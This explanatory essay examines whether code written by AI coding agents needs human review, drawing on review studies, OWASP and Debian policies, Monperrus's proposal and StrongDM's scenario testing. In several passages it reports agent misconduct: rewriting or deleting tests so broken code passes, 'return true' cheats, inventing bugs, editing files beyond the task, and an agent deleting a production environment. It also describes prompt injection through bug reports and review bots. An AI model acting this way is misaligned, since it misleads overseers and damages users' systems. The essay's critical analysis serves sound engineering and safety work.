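# Review and Testing of Code Written by AI Agents

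## What review and testing do for a human engineer's code, and what an agent gets

Code review and automated testing are the two checks software teams most often apply to a change before it goes into a product. In code review, someone other than the author examines the proposed change before the team accepts it. In automated testing, a computer runs the program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Both practices developed when people wrote the code. A growing share of code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until they report a task done. Their code often goes into use without independent review, or with no checks beyond those the agent ran itself.

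How much that loss matters depends partly on what the checks achieved for human engineers. Most professional teams review code, but there is less evidence that review catches faults than its popularity would suggest.

### One change by a junior engineer

Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month, and a team lead gives the fix to an engineer a few months out of university.

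She starts by asking colleagues whether the day ends at midnight at head office or at midnight where the customer lives, and whether the accounts department already corrects the totals by hand. Such questions are a normal part of the job. For *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon spent 85 hours watching eight recent graduates in their first six months at Microsoft. According to a report of Begel's conference talk, *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), new developers read far more code than they write, and their problems come mainly from poor communication and less from weak technical skills.

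She then changes a few lines and runs the test suite, the project's set of automated tests. Colleagues wrote most of those tests over several years, so the suite checks requirements she has never heard of. If her fix breaks the annual report, a test may fail and reveal a regression, which is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. She also adds a test of her own for the last day of the month.

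Next she submits a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for the project. (Meta calls it a diff.) This triggers continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the code and runs the test suite on each proposed change. Many teams set conditions that a change must meet before it is merged, or accepted into the shared code. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in the review tool Gerrit. A team can require a positive score from at least one reviewer, who reads the change, and one verifier, who runs tests on it. The verifier can be a person or the continuous integration service.

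A senior colleague then reads the change. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied this step at Google in *Modern Code Review*, using logs of about nine million changes. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author replies or uploads a new version, and the reviewer finally marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed review in under four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision. In the shop's case, the senior might point out that another file already contains a function for month ends. The junior revises the code, the tests run again, the senior approves and the change goes in.

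This is a recorded review because the platform keeps the comments and the approval. If a colleague reads the change but doesn't comment or approve it, the platform has no record of that reading, so counts of recorded reviews miss some of it.

### The same change by an agent

Suppose the team lead gives the task to a coding agent instead. Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* describes a coding agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model searches files, edits them, runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Some minutes later, the agent produces a pull request. This is an agent-written change, meaning that a coding agent produced most of its code.

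An agent mostly lacks the conversations a human engineer has with colleagues. It can ask the person who started it a question, if that person is available and the setup allows it, but it does not overhear that the accounts team corrects the totals by hand. If the task description doesn't specify a time zone, the agent has to pick one. If it picks the wrong one, its tests will probably make the same mistake, and they will pass. The agent then reports the wrong change as finished and nothing flags it, which is called a silent miss.

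The existing test suite still runs, but it is a weaker check because the agent can usually edit the tests as well as the code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, warns of agents that change a behaviour and then rewrite the test to match the new, broken behaviour. Osmani also advises looking for deleted tests and lowered coverage thresholds. A junior engineer can make the same changes, but a colleague has to approve them.

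Review by a colleague is the step that varies most. A person may read the agent's change carefully, or a reviewing agent may, meaning an AI system that examines a change and comments on it, accepts it or rejects it. When the model that wrote the change also reviews it, in the same conversation or a new one, this is called self-review. Sometimes nobody reads the change, though how often this happens differs a great deal between projects. Revision suffers too. Osmani observes that agents tend to abandon a pull request once a reviewer gives subjective feedback, which is much of what reviewers give.

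The contrast has limits, because agents often go through the same merge gate and test suite as people. A project can require a passing build and one approval from every author, and an agent's fix that breaks the annual report will fail the same test as the junior's. Osmani values continuous integration because a confident explanation cannot change its result. But the suite covers only what earlier engineers thought to test, and the fault survived because nobody at the shop had tested the last day of the month.

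### Two kinds of author

A junior engineer remembers her previous tasks. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, a study of eight product groups at Microsoft, reports that new hires often need weeks or months to become as productive as their colleagues, and that they spend this time learning the system. An agent's underlying model does not normally change between tasks. The agent carries over only what the team or the tool has stored in notes and instruction files, which helps only if the right information was stored.

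Feedback therefore helps a human engineer and an agent differently. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan reported that programmers who learned within days which errors they were prone to usually did better later in the same project. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving ones, and suggested that reviewers need to ask less as authors get to know the code. This is consistent with engineers learning from review, though reviewers may also comment less because they trust people they know. A comment on an agent's pull request improves that pull request, but the next one benefits only if someone writes the lesson down where the agent will read it.

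Reviewers also learn from reviewing. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that developers at Microsoft considered only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. If a team stops reading changes, its engineers no longer learn to review them well.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft, found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding a change, above all the reason for it. In 20% to 40% of cases, reviewers went to talk to the author in person. The junior can explain why she chose head-office time. The agent may have weighed the same alternatives, but Osmani notes that the tool usually discards that reasoning once the code exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. Osmani considers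 this a fixable fault in the tools and suggests having the agent attach a log of what it intended and what it ruled out.

Human engineers don't reliably explain their code either. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% of whom said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review. The difference is that a reviewer can ask a human engineer about anything the description leaves out.

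The junior also answers for her work. If the report is wrong again next month, she and the colleague who approved her change will be asked about it. Nobody can page a model at three in the morning, as Osmani puts it, so responsibility falls on whoever merged the change. This rule is workable, but it can make someone responsible for code that nobody has understood.

The last difference is speed. Osmani argues that code review worked because writing code was the slow and expensive step, and a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Reviewers kept up without anyone having planned for it, and the team learned how the system fitted together by reading the code. Agents remove that advantage because they can produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

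The median developer at Google wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. McIntosh and colleagues count a review as hasty if it goes faster than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, reviewing a thousand-line change written by an agent would take five hours, more than the average Google developer spent on review in a week.

However, Osmani makes the past look a little better than it was. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend six hours a week reviewing, and that the median wait for all the necessary approvals is about 24 hours. In the survey that Houck cites, getting timely feedback was already among the three main difficulties. Reviewers kept pace with human code, but changes still waited in a queue. These delays don't change the arithmetic about agents, but they mean that agents add their output to a system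 with little slack.

### Three ways a safeguard can be lacking

Complaints about "unreviewed AI code" run together three situations that need different remedies.

In the simplest case, nobody reviews a change before it is merged, or no test covers the behaviour it alters. The team has to add the missing check.

Some teams have a check in name only. Somebody clicks "approve" without reading, or the tests would pass whatever the code did. Monperrus, who wants agents to replace mandatory human reviewers, contends that human review of agent code generally ends up like this. Real scrutiny takes too much effort, so reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. This is a plausible account of how tired people behave, but he cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which is about code that people wrote. Another approval of the same kind would not help such a team, which needs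 to find out whether its existing check ever blocks a change.

The remaining possibility is that the agent checks its own work. If it misread the task, its tests or its review may repeat the misreading, so even a thorough check can miss the error. Osmani extends this worry to chains in which one agent writes, another reviews and a third judges. If the models come from the same family, they may have the same blind spots and confidently approve each other's mistakes. One way to make the check independent is to use hidden tests, which the agent that wrote the code can neither see nor change.

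Human teams had all of these problems before AI agents wrote code, and McIntosh and colleagues measured them. They counted changes that nobody reviewed, changes that reviewers approved hastily or without discussion, and changes that only their author approved. They regarded the self-approved changes as essentially unreviewed.

### How well human review worked before agents

The strongest figures for human review are also the oldest, and come from Fagan's inspections at IBM. These were formal meetings of about four people: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each prepared individually, using the design documents and lists of common errors. In the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, talked through every piece of logic at roughly 150 lines of code an hour, while the others looked for errors but did not discuss solutions. Afterwards, the moderator made sure that the author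 had fixed every error, and if more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

In one insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, inspections of the design and code found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of testing and six months of use. In a systems programming case, the share was about two thirds. These percentages exclude errors that nobody found, and they include errors caught by inspecting the design as well as the code. Fagan was reporting on IBM's own method and cautioned that the results could not represent every situation. Still, they suggest that people can find most of the errors in a program if an organisation gives them enough time. For systems software, each inspection took 90 to 100 person-hours.

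Modern review is usually one or two colleagues reading a small change on a screen when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and in both groups 44% named finding defects as the main reason for review. They also sorted 570 review comments by hand. The largest group, 29%, proposed improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused parts. Requests for explanation and the answers to them came second. Defects made up 14%, and 65 of those 78 comments concerned logical issues, mostly simple ones such as a forgotten corner case. Five concerned security. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it leaves out reviews with one comment or none.

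Two years later, Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported similar proportions in "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs." About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability. They concluded that reviews often miss functional faults that should stop a change.

The paper's title claims more than its data support. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments about defects does not measure the share of defects that reviewers detect. A reviewer who leaves twenty comments, three of them about faults, may have caught every fault in the change or only one in ten. To judge a reviewer, we need the share of wrong changes the reviewer accepts (the wrong-accept rate) and the share of correct changes the reviewer rejects (the correct-reject rate). Neither Microsoft paper gives these rates. Bacchelli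 and Bird's interviews do support a weaker claim, that reviewers seldom raise deep design problems and that many of them know it.

McIntosh and colleagues measured the effect of review by counting the defects that surfaced after release. They studied four releases of three open-source systems, Qt, VTK and ITK, and asked whether components with less review had more defects, after allowing for factors such as size and earlier defects. The share of reviewed changes made a significant difference in two of the four releases. Even full coverage did not guarantee an absence of defects, since 222 of the 254 components of Qt 5.0.0 with defects after release had had every change reviewed. The quality of the review seemed to matter more. Changes without discussion were associated with more defects in all three releases where the researchers could test this, self-approval in one release, and hasty review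 in another. At the extreme, their model predicted five additional defects in a component where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. The journal version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also reports a significant link between reviewers' expertise and software quality.

These results did not hold up well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which variables the analyst kept. For Qt 5.0, the model accounted for about 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. A second analysis, which mapped how the measures depend on one another,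 showed no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to occur in files that had already had many defects, and such files go on having them. Krutauz and colleagues took their findings to McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones do.

These findings do not prove that review is useless, nor do they establish how many defects ordinary review prevents. Chrome's developers have to review every change, so its data cannot show what would happen if they stopped.

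Reviewers still value code review, largely for reasons other than finding faults. In Sadowski and colleagues' survey at Google, all 44 respondents agreed that review was valuable, and two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. One of the company's first employees told the researchers that Google had introduced review mainly so that developers would write code that others could understand. A replacement for the human reviewer therefore has to meet a fairly low and poorly measured standard for finding faults. It would also have to provide the understanding that a second person used to gain by reading the code, and counting the faults it catches will not show whether it does.

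## The case for a human reviewer on every change

The most cautious response to these gaps is to keep the old rule that a person must examine every change before it goes in, whether an engineer or an agent wrote it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one extreme of a debate, with AI agents merging changes on their own at the other. It cites two texts as requiring human review of all pull requests, though both call for somewhat less than that: the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers, and the *General Resolution* (2026) from Debian, a volunteer project that makes a widely used version of the Linux operating system.

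### What OWASP and Debian demand

OWASP requires every AI-generated change to have a human owner who is responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. A developer must explicitly approve the change before the merge, and the approval means that the developer "has reviewed and understood the change." Teams should record who approved what and which model they used, and they may not accept a reviewing agent's approval in place of a person's. OWASP's reason is that AI tools "do not accept responsibility for the code they generate."

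However, OWASP does not require the approver to be a second person. The engineer who gave the agent its task could satisfy the rule by reading and approving the result. Sensitive files, such as deployment scripts, are the only ones for which OWASP advises teams to name specific reviewers.

Debian's developers voted in August 2026 on eight proposals, ranging from a ban on AI-written contributions to permission with conditions. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI," defeated each of the others head to head and beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. It neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors must "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI output before submitting it, and they remain accountable for it. Otherwise the standards are the same as for any other contribution. The resolution therefore requires submitters to read their changes but doesn't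 add a requirement for a second reader, so Newman and colleagues overstate what Debian decided.

Debian's rule depends on contributors doing that reading. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Although 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, only 48% said they always checked it before committing.

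Neither text requires someone other than the submitter to read every change, so the case for such a rule has to rest on the arguments people give for human review.

### Someone has to answer for the change

One argument for human review is accountability. According to OWASP, a developer who says "the AI wrote it" is still responsible for the code. A company can't hold a model to account, so it needs a person who knew what the change did and accepted it. Requiring approval is meant to guarantee that every change has such a person.

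Many reviewers want the same guarantee. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests that the respondents believed AI had largely written. The researchers emailed developers on established open-source projects and people who had commented on pull requests in projects where coding agents were active. They also shared the questionnaire on LinkedIn. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 such pull requests. Two researchers sorted the written answers into themes.

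Before reviewing an agent-written change, 42% of respondents looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32% checked for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent asks submitters to "confirm they understand the change and will maintain it." Some projects formally require this. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

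But the person accountable for a change can be the person who submitted it. Another respondent said that a human submits every pull request at their workplace and is responsible for it "in the same way" whether or not AI generated it. Accountability is therefore a good argument for a named owner, but it supports a second reader only if the owner's assurance isn't enough. Accountability also fails if the owner never understood the change.

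### What nobody wrote down

If the shop's accounts team corrects the totals by hand, a colleague who knows this will see that the agent's fix would result in the totals being corrected twice. The test suite won't catch this, because nobody wrote a test that covers the manual correction.

Rahman and colleagues asked how communication changes when AI wrote the code. In 38% of the substantive answers, respondents described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. One respondent wrote that "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does," and complained of having to supply it "over and over again."

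The respondents also rated how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. For documentation updates, 85% would probably accept a person's change and 67% an AI's. The gap was widest for refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing its behaviour: 52% would probably accept a person's version and 20% an AI's. This is consistent with the case for human review, since tests can pass even when a rewrite has changed behaviour they don't cover. But the questionnaire always asked about the human version first, and the AI version's wording put more emphasis on explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

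Teams can also document their unwritten knowledge. One respondent's team updates the agent's instruction file whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code, and developers in Newman and colleagues' study suggested documenting implicit knowledge for AI tools. The more a team records, the less it needs a reviewer to supply this knowledge, though it can only record what somebody thinks of. The argument fails altogether when the reviewer doesn't know the context either, as when an engineer who has never spoken to the accounts team approves the double correction.

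### A security reader who is not the author

Independent review matters most for security, because an attacker may have influenced the agent that wrote the code. A coding agent can treat any text it reads as an instruction. OWASP describes an attacker who hides a command in a bug report. When a developer asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent may also obey the command and, for example, weaken a security control in an unrelated file.

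Agents also make security mistakes when no attacker prompts them. They suggest software packages that don't exist, and attackers then register malicious packages under those names. Agents also routinely edit files outside the task, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook those edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in work with agents. It also doesn't accept a passing test suite as evidence of security if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

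A reviewing agent is an imperfect substitute for a human here, because it also reads the attacker's text and may follow instructions in it. People can be careless or deceived, but they don't carry out commands they find in a bug report. OWASP warns that an attacker can use a malicious pull request to make a review bot leak an organisation's secrets.

Still, human review helps only if the reviewer notices the flaw, and very few of the comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample concerned security. Several of OWASP's own remedies are automatic. Programs can check packages against lists of known vulnerabilities, flag deleted tests and detect characters that a person would miss because most editors don't display them. If such tools and a reviewing agent shielded from hostile text together caught more flaws than people do, the security argument would call for an independent check, but not necessarily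 a human one.

### Learning the system by reading it

Some defenders of human review value it because it helps a team understand its code. The developers in Newman and colleagues' study thought that review now mattered less for learning programming techniques but still mattered for maintaining a mental model of how the codebase's parts fit together.

Matthias Geiger, who proposed the ban that Debian's developers rejected, worried about who would run the project in future. He argued that newcomers who depend on language models don't learn how Debian's packages and processes work, so they can't replace experienced members who burn out. He also argued that reviewing the newcomers' submissions makes burnout more likely.

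People learn from review only if they read carefully, though, and few will learn much from skimming a thousand generated lines. A team could also learn its system through activities such as design discussions, regular code walkthroughs or fixing faults. Its engineers would then still need to read a good deal of code, but not every change, and not necessarily before the merge.

Human review of agent-written code may also teach less than it used to. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 28% of the substantive answers about communication described a more direct, less educational tone. One respondent called AI reviews "purely transactional" and felt free to be "totally blunt." A newcomer who used an agent might have learned something from a longer explanation.

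### What reviewers expect in return

Requiring a person to read every change takes up reviewers' time, and reviewers in the survey offered that time conditionally. Among 128 usable answers about differences in effort, 57% described giving more attention when the author had visibly worked on the change. In 45%, reviewers described switching to auditing, where they checked whether the code was safe to merge but had little interest in helping the author. In 43%, they expressed strain or frustration at having work passed on to them. One respondent felt that authors who did this used the reviewer as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot." A minority, 17%, thought that only the quality and ownership of the code mattered, however the author had produced it.

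Reviewers also put off changes that would take too much effort to review. The most common reason for deferring or skipping an agent-written pull request was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 65% selected. Half selected very large changes that the author had not broken down, half selected missing tests for changed behaviour, and a third selected authors who had not answered earlier comments. Only 8% said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such problems.

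Rahman and colleagues call the work left to the reviewer "reviewability debt." Their respondents mostly wanted contributors to do that work rather than be turned away. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting a low-effort AI change, 56% would ask for a demonstration of understanding before reviewing it, while 13% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output.

These findings rest on what people reported, not on observation, and the questionnaire prompted them about low-effort AI submissions. It didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found. But similar complaints came up at Debian, where Gard Spreemann proposed disallowing AI output as a direct contribution because the extra care it needs often falls on people who didn't use the AI. His proposal beat "none of the above" by 213 votes to 192 but lost to the winning proposal by 251 to 139. A team that requires human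 review without asking anything of contributors is likely to get a longer queue or reluctant approvals.

### An outage without a second approval

In December 2025, Amazon had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that its cloud customers use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* later reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment." According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. The Stack relates that an Amazon employee told the newspaper the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention."

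Amazon blamed user error. It said that someone had misconfigured an access role, which could have happened with any tool or with a manual action, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. According to TechTarget, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. It called the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false." It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

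The two explanations are compatible, since overly broad permissions and the lack of required approval can both contribute to the damage an agent does. The incident is good evidence for requiring a second person to approve powerful actions on a live system. It is weaker evidence for having someone read every code change, because narrower permissions might have prevented the interruption without a reviewer.

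Outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026 are weaker evidence still. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, there was no agent-written change for a reviewer to catch.

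### Approval as an empty click

These arguments all depend on the reviewer reading the change, and Monperrus expects reviewers to approve without reading. The platform would then record an approval and the name of an accountable person, but nobody would have checked the change or learned anything from it.

Defenders of human review can answer that reviewers approve changes without careful reading because they have too little time and the changes are too big, and that a team can fix both problems. Newman and colleagues recommend that organisations put more resources into review and count it in performance evaluations. They also recommend that developers put their changes through rounds of AI review before asking a colleague to look. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 45% of the substantive answers about new review practices mentioned ways to limit the size or volume of agent-written changes.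 One reviewer no longer reads broad generated refactorings in one pass and asks for "smaller staged PRs" instead. Another respondent proposed limiting how many AI-authored pull requests one contributor can have open at once.

This is a sensible reply, though neither study tested whether reviewers find more faults under these conditions. Smaller changes are easier to read carefully, but a thousand lines take as long to read in ten pull requests as in one, and each piece can look correct when the fault lies in how they fit together. A team that wants a person to read every change carefully has to find time for that reading or limit its agents to as many changes as people can read.

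## The case for replacing human review with agents and automated tests

Some engineers would rather give up human review than limit their agents to human reading speed, but they disagree about what should replace it. Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wants an agent to review each change instead of a colleague. A team at StrongDM, a security software company, goes further by having no one read its code and judging its programs by how they behave when they run.

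### A reviewing agent instead of a colleague

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people. He also argues that human review of agent-written code gives false assurance and can't keep up with the volume, and that for most routine changes, the drawbacks of mandatory human review now outweigh its benefits. He reports no new experiment and relies on benchmarks, earlier studies and companies' experience.

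He takes the goals of review from Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that an agent should be better at finding defects because it can consider the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function the change touches, while a human reviewer mostly sees the changed lines. It can also write a fix and test it without waiting for the author. To pass on knowledge, it can explain any code on request and update the documentation at every merge, which he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's remarks.

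His most striking figures come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects. An early system based on GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70%. These figures measure how well agents write fixes, since a task counts as solved if the agent's fix passes the project's tests. A reviewer has to decide whether someone else's change is wrong, often after the tests have passed. Skill at writing code probably helps with reviewing it, but Monperrus is extrapolating when he treats these figures as evidence of how well agents review.

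Monperrus has weaker evidence on reviewing itself. He cites a 2022 study of CodeReviewer, a model trained on past code changes and reviewers' comments on them. He says its comments were as good as a trained person's or better in a good share of the test cases. But comments of similar quality don't show that the model catches as many faults as a person does. Although Monperrus writes that agents already meet every goal of review, he also calls for a controlled comparison of agents and people on changes with known defects, and says that without one, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence."

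He lists keeping the team aware of changes as a goal, but when he goes through the list he discusses security instead and never explains how an agent would keep the team informed. He accepts that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people pick up unwritten knowledge. His remedies are pair programming (two engineers working on the same code together), design discussions and mentoring, all of which take people's time.

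In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, John Allspaw (2026), of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, objects to the method of dividing review into functions and showing that a machine can perform each one, which he calls "the substitution myth." When an experienced engineer reads a change and says "I don't understand this," he argues, the confusion is itself a finding, because it means the code is too complex or its purpose is unclear. A language model will process the code whether or not it is clear, so it can't give that signal.

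*Refinement Code Review*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, says that well-tested code doesn't need to be comprehensible if nobody ever has to look at it again. But it says such code is likely to be extremely rare. It also makes an exception for security, since code can work for years before an attacker finds a flaw in it.

### False assurance and the independence of the checker

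Some measurements support the claim that human review can't keep up. Houck reports that diffs per developer per month at Meta rose by 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, draws support for the same claim from a study by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, which used data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

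The claim about false assurance is harder to establish. Monperrus expects human reviewers to give empty approvals because they won't see the errors in plausible code when they read it on a screen. Even if he is right, another model may miss the same errors, since the code may look plausible to it for the same reasons. Monperrus therefore specifies that the reviewing agent be independent, and much of his case depends on that independence.

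He lists whether models from the same family share blind spots as an open question. He proposes running several reviewing agents, preferably based on different models, and merging a change only if they all agree. If three agents each have a wrong-accept rate of 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept a given wrong change only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same faults, the rate stays at 20% and the two extra reviews are useless. Requiring agreement also blocks more correct changes. If each agent rejects 10% of correct changes, and those mistakes are unrelated too, at least one agent will object to 27% of correct changes.

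Using different models doesn't help when they all lack the same information. In the online shop example, the task description leaves out the accounts team's manual correction, so agents from three different companies could all approve code that applies the correction a second time.

### Whether the costs now exceed the benefits

Monperrus estimates that review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours and also delays changes while they wait. He cites Sadowski and colleagues for the hours, though their average of 3.2 hours a week is about 8% of a forty-hour week. Czerwonka and colleagues report six hours, which would be 15%. He argues that as agents find more defects, fewer remain that only a human reviewer would have caught, and at some point finding them is no longer worth the time and delay. He says that this point "has already been reached."

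He gives no figure for the defects that only people catch, so he is predicting where the balance lies, not calculating it. He also assumes what he set out to show, that agents find most of what people find.

*Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), an engineering manager's audit, suggests that ordinary review may add little. Cate had AI agents turn one team's past review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. The agents found about 700 issues, 71% of which neither human reviewers nor the team's existing AI review bots had raised. Missing these issues caused no obvious harm. Of the 345 missed issues that the agents could trace, 20 were followed by a bug fix or a revert on the same lines, compared with about 17 expected at the rate for other new code in the same pull requests.

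This supports Monperrus's low opinion of human review, but it also weakens the case for his alternative. If the missed issues did so little harm, an agent that catches them all isn't worth much either. The audit covers a single team and followed each change for at most 42 days, so it could not measure the harm from code that becomes harder to modify over several years.

### The exceptions and the replies to critics

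Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and code whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. The last exception covers the shop's report, but nobody could apply it there because the team lead doesn't know about the manual correction either, so the change looks like a routine bug fix.

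He answers several other objections:

- **Missed defects.** An unsure person usually says so, while a model may silently approve. Besides using several agents, he wants developers to train reviewing agents to say "I don't know" and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right.
- **Security flaws.** A model may overlook the kind of vulnerability that it tends to write. He proposes leaving security approval to models that specialise in it.
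- **Architecture.** Reviewers who look at one change at a time seldom judge a system's long-term design, so teams should protect it through design documents and separate architecture reviews. Bacchelli and Bird's interviews support him here.
- **Ethics and accountability.** Teams should settle ethical questions when they decide what to build. As for accountability, continuous integration already blocks releases without a named person behind every verdict.

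The comparison with continuous integration is weak because in most teams a person still approves each change, even when the build passes. Under Monperrus's proposal, the agent's approval would determine whether a routine change is merged.

He has no solution for attackers who hide instructions in a pull request. He accepts that human reviewers don't face this danger and that no defence fully solves it. Yet he expects open-source projects, where any stranger can submit a pull request, to benefit especially from agent review because their maintainers have too little time.

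### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started a team at the company with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets out two rules: people must not write code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In what the team calls a software factory, people describe what the software should do, and agents write it, run it and revise it until it passes the checks. This approach doesn't require an agent to be a good judge of code.

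The project made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. McCarthy's example is `return true`, which makes a function return "true" for every input. If the function checks whether a user may open a file, that line will pass any test that only tries permitted users. Agents could also rewrite the stored tests to match their code, which Osmani warns about.

The team therefore replaced tests with what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes something a user wants to do from beginning to end, and the team often stores it outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't see it. McCarthy compares this to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that developers withhold from a model during training and later use to test it.

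However, the holdout scenarios are only partly hidden from the agent. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, a sample of the program's output goes back into the process, which repeats until they pass and keep passing. Each failure can give the agent a hint about what the scenarios test. In machine learning, a holdout set becomes less reliable the more often developers use it to choose their next step, and the same could happen here. A team could guard against this by keeping some scenarios out of the loop and running them only before a release.

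StrongDM's software has to work with other companies' services, and running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real ones would exceed their usage limits. The team had agents build imitations of six of them, including Slack, Okta and Google Drive, which it calls digital twins. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Each twin had to be compatible with the libraries programmers ordinarily use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees then asked for access to various systems, as real ones would. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each twin with the live service until it finds no more differences. The twins also let the team try out failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

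Much of the software that StrongDM builds contains language models, so the same request can produce different results, and a simple pass or fail is often too rigid. The team instead measures "satisfaction," the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often makes that judgement, so its errors affect the score. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs would satisfy the user. A judge that passes 98% of the good runs and half of the bad ones will pass 882 good runs and 50 bad ones, giving a score of 93.2% when the true figure is 90%. The score also counts all failures equally, although in software that manages permissions, showing a confusing message matters much less than giving a former employee access to the payroll.

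Chauhan acknowledges such weaknesses in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026). He warns that the check may test for the wrong thing, that the agent may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and that a twin may drift away from the real service. His advice is milder than the team's rules. He prefers to let obvious changes through and hold risky ones for a person to review. He wants each pull request to include evidence, such as one run that shows the bug before the change and another that shows it gone afterwards. He also says the agent must be free to report that no change is needed, because otherwise it may invent a bug to fix.

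None of this shows how reliable the resulting software is. McCarthy gives no defect counts and no comparison with reviewed code. Willison saw working demonstrations, which show that a team of three could build such a system. The team built security software, which he called the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. Scenarios work well for checking that a program does what users want, but they reveal a security hole only if someone thought to include the attack.

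The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less at that price. The sum covers writing the code as well as checking it, but it still casts some doubt on Monperrus's assumption that agents are cheaper.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a separate concern that this way of working disrupts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulation isn't ready for it. StrongDM as a company can still answer for its product, but after a failure, no engineer could say they had read the faulty code or explain why they had thought it safe.

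### OpenAI's agent-built product

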